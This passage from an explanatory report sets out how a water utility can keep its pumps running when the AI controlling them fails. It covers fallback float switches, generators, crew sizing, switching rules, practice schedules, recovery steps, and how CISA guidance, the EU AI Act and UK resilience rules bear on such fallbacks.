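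In the original example, it took three hours to notice a fault and restart the pump, which would now be too long. If the alarm cuts the hour spent noticing to 10 minutes, the crew finishes with only 10 minutes to spare. Raising all the starting levels by 15 percentage points for the summer would add an hour to that margin.

A crew can reach only one station in time, so the utility needs enough crews for the number of switches likely to stick at once. If each switch has a 5 per cent chance of sticking, independently of the others, one crew is enough in about 74 per cent of such failures, two in 92 per cent and three in 98 per cent. The utility chooses three. It also insulates the switches, because a hard frost could jam many of them at once.

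Three two-person crews require half the field staff, so everyone is on call every other week. The crews can start the pumps, but running three stations manually day and night would take more than 14 people. The utility therefore stores spare float switches, which a crew can fit within a day. Without this calculation, it might have made the same mistake as Waymo, which had too few remote staff when many cars needed help at once.

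### Give it power, communications and data of its own

A fallback that shares its power or network with the AI may fail with it. According to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's summary of the American version of the programme, operators should plan for unreliable outside connections and for attackers who already have some access to the control network.

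Each station has a diesel generator that burns 25 litres an hour while the pump runs. The pump moves 300 cubic metres an hour, so on the hottest day it runs 60 per cent of the time and the generator uses 15 litres an hour on average. A 600-litre tank lasts 40 hours, well over the 15 and a half hours it took to restore Spain's grid in 2025. Once the tanks run out, the 20 stations would together need 7,200 litres a day. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators will compete for fuel, chemicals and contractors in a crisis, so the utility arranges priority deliveries in advance.

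The utility also has to communicate with stations spread across a region. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends dedicated fibres or wavelengths where the operator has its own cables. It accepts that complete physical isolation may not be feasible for operators with scattered sites. Those using a telephone company's lines are advised to treat the lines as potentially hostile and encrypt the traffic with a separate device. The utility buys hand-held radios that work without the mobile network. If the radios also fail, the float switches keep the water flowing, but staff in the control room can no longer see the tank levels.

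Staff also need information that doesn't come from the AI. WaterISAC, a group that shares security information among water utilities, encourages members in *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* to keep a printed copy of their isolation plan. The utility also keeps valve maps and an offline copy of the controller program. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. At a pumping station, they could read a gauge on the tank and listen to the pump.

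### Decide who may switch, and on what signal

The utility writes down who can move a station to its fallback and what should prompt them:

| Signal | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| No valid instruction from the AI for 10 minutes | Controller returns to 60 and 95 per cent | Nobody, it is automatic |
| Tank falls to 58 per cent | Float switch starts the pump | Nobody, it is automatic |
| Forecast wrong by more than 15 per cent for three hours | All stations go to fixed levels | Duty operator, who must switch |
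| Operator doubts the AI for any other reason | Any or all stations go to fixed levels | Duty operator, who needs no permission |
| Suspected cyberattack | Staff disconnect networks in stages | Shift supervisor |

The last response follows the Australian Signals Directorate's example of a fictional electricity company. The company first blocks remote workers, then remote access from its own premises, then all links to office systems. Next it cuts the less important links to other control networks, and finally it isolates its vital systems completely. Staff can stop early if the danger passes, but the company must be able to complete the final stage.

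A cheap fallback makes it easier for a utility to act when it only suspects a fault. An unnecessary day on fixed levels costs the utility $1,100. If a faulty AI would do $110,000 of damage in that day, switching to fixed levels is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 per cent.

Too many false alarms could still make staff ignore the monitor. CISA tells operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose the AI goes wrong on two days a year, and the monitor catches both but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other 363 days. That makes three or four false alarms, so roughly one alarm in three will be real. This is tolerable when each false alarm costs $1,100, but probably not when each one stops a factory.

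### Rehearse and keep the skill

The utility tests the whole arrangement by disconnecting the AI, the office network and the outside suppliers at the same time. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this because testing one system at a time may miss a dependency. One day a month, the utility also runs on fixed levels and operators make their own demand forecast. This costs about $13,000 a year in electricity, or 3 per cent of what the AI saves.

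Operators need to do the work themselves on those days. CISA says that overseeing an AI also keeps people trained, but Bainbridge's warning about advisory software makes that doubtful if operators only approve the AI's suggestions.

Some faults are too dangerous to stage on live equipment, such as a chlorine overdose or a pressure surge that could burst a main. Staff can practise responding to these in a simulator, which the utility could share with neighbouring utilities. A good simulator would use each utility's recorded data, so that operators learn how their own tanks and pipes behave.

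How often people should practise depends on how fast their skill decays. Suppose that practice restores a skill to 100 per cent and that after t months without practice the remaining share is e^(−t/12). About 37 per cent would be left after a year. To keep it above 80 per cent:

t < −12 × ln(0.8) ≈ 2.7 months

Each crew member would therefore need at least five sessions a year. The interval between sessions would double to 5.4 months if skill decayed half as fast, and shrink to about two months if practice restored skill to only 95 per cent.

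These intervals are illustrative, because nobody knows how quickly skills decay for most tasks. Skills may not follow this curve, and the studies of pilots suggest that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. The utility could begin with practice every 2.7 months and measure how well its own staff retain their skills. If crews who had not practised for three months scored 90 per cent on average, the same kind of curve would give an interval of about 6.4 months between practices. Scoring pump starting and fault diagnosis separately would show whether one needs more practice than the other.

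### Plan the return to normal

Switching the AI back on too soon could cause a second failure. It can still give wrong answers after it returns to service, so the analysts in ITPro's article recommend checking its outputs before relying on it. After an attack, the latest backup may contain the same corrupted data, so the organisation must also work out which version is safe. If the AI can take actions, staff may need to undo its mistakes without undoing legitimate changes. Recording the AI's actions under its own identity, as CISA advises, would make this easier.

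A utility may have to begin repairs while it is still cut off. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that recovery under the American programme includes restoring systems in isolation, with local procedures and manual operation where necessary. The utility therefore needs its own installation files and someone who can use them.

The tanks also take time to refill after a serious failure. If they average 30 per cent full, they need 15,600 cubic metres to reach 95 per cent. The treatment works can produce 3,800 cubic metres an hour and customers normally use 2,400, so refilling takes about 11 hours. In a heatwave customers use 3,600, and refilling takes more than three days. The utility keeps the AI off until the tanks are full because the AI has little data on periods when tanks are low across a whole region.

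For the following week the AI only makes suggestions, and operators compare them with their own decisions. If the suggestions are sound, the utility gives the AI control of four stations a day, so a remaining fault would affect four stations at first instead of 20.

### What the rules require

Rules on AI and rules on continuity cover different parts of this design:

| Rule | Applies to | Stopping or replacing the AI | Keeping the service going | Legal force |
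|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners' guidance, December 2025 | AI in industrial control systems | Set thresholds for returning to systems without AI | Return to older automation or manual operation, for no stated time | Voluntary |
| CI Fortify, 2025–2026 | Vital control systems, with or without AI | Disconnect networks in stages | Three months in isolation at a set level of service | Advice |
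| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | High-risk AI | Override, and a stop that leaves the system safe | Backup plans are one option | Binding from December 2027 for infrastructure |
| UK operational resilience rules | Financial firms | Nothing specific to AI | Stay within impact tolerances in severe but plausible disruptions | Binding |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms | Nothing specific to AI | Test systems, report incidents and manage dependence on suppliers | Binding since January 2025 |

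The guidance by CISA and its partners comes closest to the utility's design, but does not specify how much service a fallback should provide. CI Fortify sets a service target and a duration, although it is mainly about cyberattacks and conflict. A utility that followed both would cover most of the steps above, but neither is legally binding.

#### The EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The staff in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which is close to what researchers call complacency.

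Most of these requirements are for override rather than a fallback. The European Commission's *Article 15* says that developers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Neither passage requires a utility to show that it can supply water for three months without the AI.

The Act's high-risk rules may not apply to the utility's pump AI. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page says that AI in water, energy and road traffic is high-risk when it is meant to be a "safety component", and gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines, calls this a narrow gateway. Software that schedules pumps to save electricity might not qualify, even if the town came to depend on it for water.

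The obligations have also been postponed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk rules that cover infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for those on AI in regulated products such as machinery.

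#### Shelby's argument about continuity

Shelby argues that rules for trustworthy AI cannot secure continuity because they focus on whether a model is accurate, fair, transparent and properly supervised. Operational resilience rules assume that any component can fail and focus on whether customers would still be served.

In one of Shelby's invented examples, a bank replaces its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model, then scraps the rules. The model may be better on everything an AI audit measures, but the bank has given up its only fallback. Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control", so human oversight does not solve the problem if too few people remain to do the work.

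Britain's financial regulators already expect firms to identify important services, map what those services depend on and test them against impact tolerances, whether or not the technology is AI. A separate regime lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The argument for fallbacks therefore does not require a new AI law, and banks cannot wait for the AI Act's later deadlines before preparing them.

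Shelby's distinction is sound, but it can make the two kinds of rule look more separate than they are. An accurate, well-monitored model needs its fallback less often, and staff who understand the model's limits are more likely to switch to the fallback in time. Shelby illustrates his framework with invented cases and acknowledges that its categories are qualitative. No one has yet shown that the framework reduces disruption in a real firm.

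These financial rules do not apply to water companies. The EU's 2022 directive on critical entities covers drinking water and requires designated operators to consider business continuity and alternative supply chains, but it does not impose the impact tolerances that British banks have to meet. Extending impact tolerances to water and power would give regulators a figure to test operators against.

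### Cost and the danger of practice

These measures would use up part of the money the AI saves. Suppose the float switches and alarms cost $140,000 and last ten years, and each year on-call pay comes to $120,000 and practice sessions cost $12,000. With the monthly days on fixed levels included, the total is about $159,000 a year, or 40 per cent of the AI's savings. Most of this is on-call pay, which the utility would probably have to pay even without AI, because ordinary controllers fail too.

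A utility should include these costs when deciding whether to buy the AI. If the remaining savings are small, a simpler system may be the better choice. CISA likewise advises operators to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI.

Manual practice can also cause the accidents it is meant to prevent. The utility reduces this danger by practising at one station at a time, in cool weather and with a full tank. At 95 per cent, the tank holds 900 cubic metres above the reserve, enough to supply the town for seven and a half hours, so the town would keep its water even if the crew failed to start the pump during a two-hour exercise. The float switch stays connected, and a second person watches for pressure surges.

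This approach doesn't work everywhere. If an AI helps doctors find cancers, switching it off for practice could harm the patients they examine that day. Doctors could instead record their own findings before looking at the AI's, so they keep practising and patients still benefit from the AI. This takes longer, and hospitals would have to test whether it preserves the skill. Where neither live practice nor a simulator is safe and realistic enough, the fallback should depend as little as possible on manual skill.
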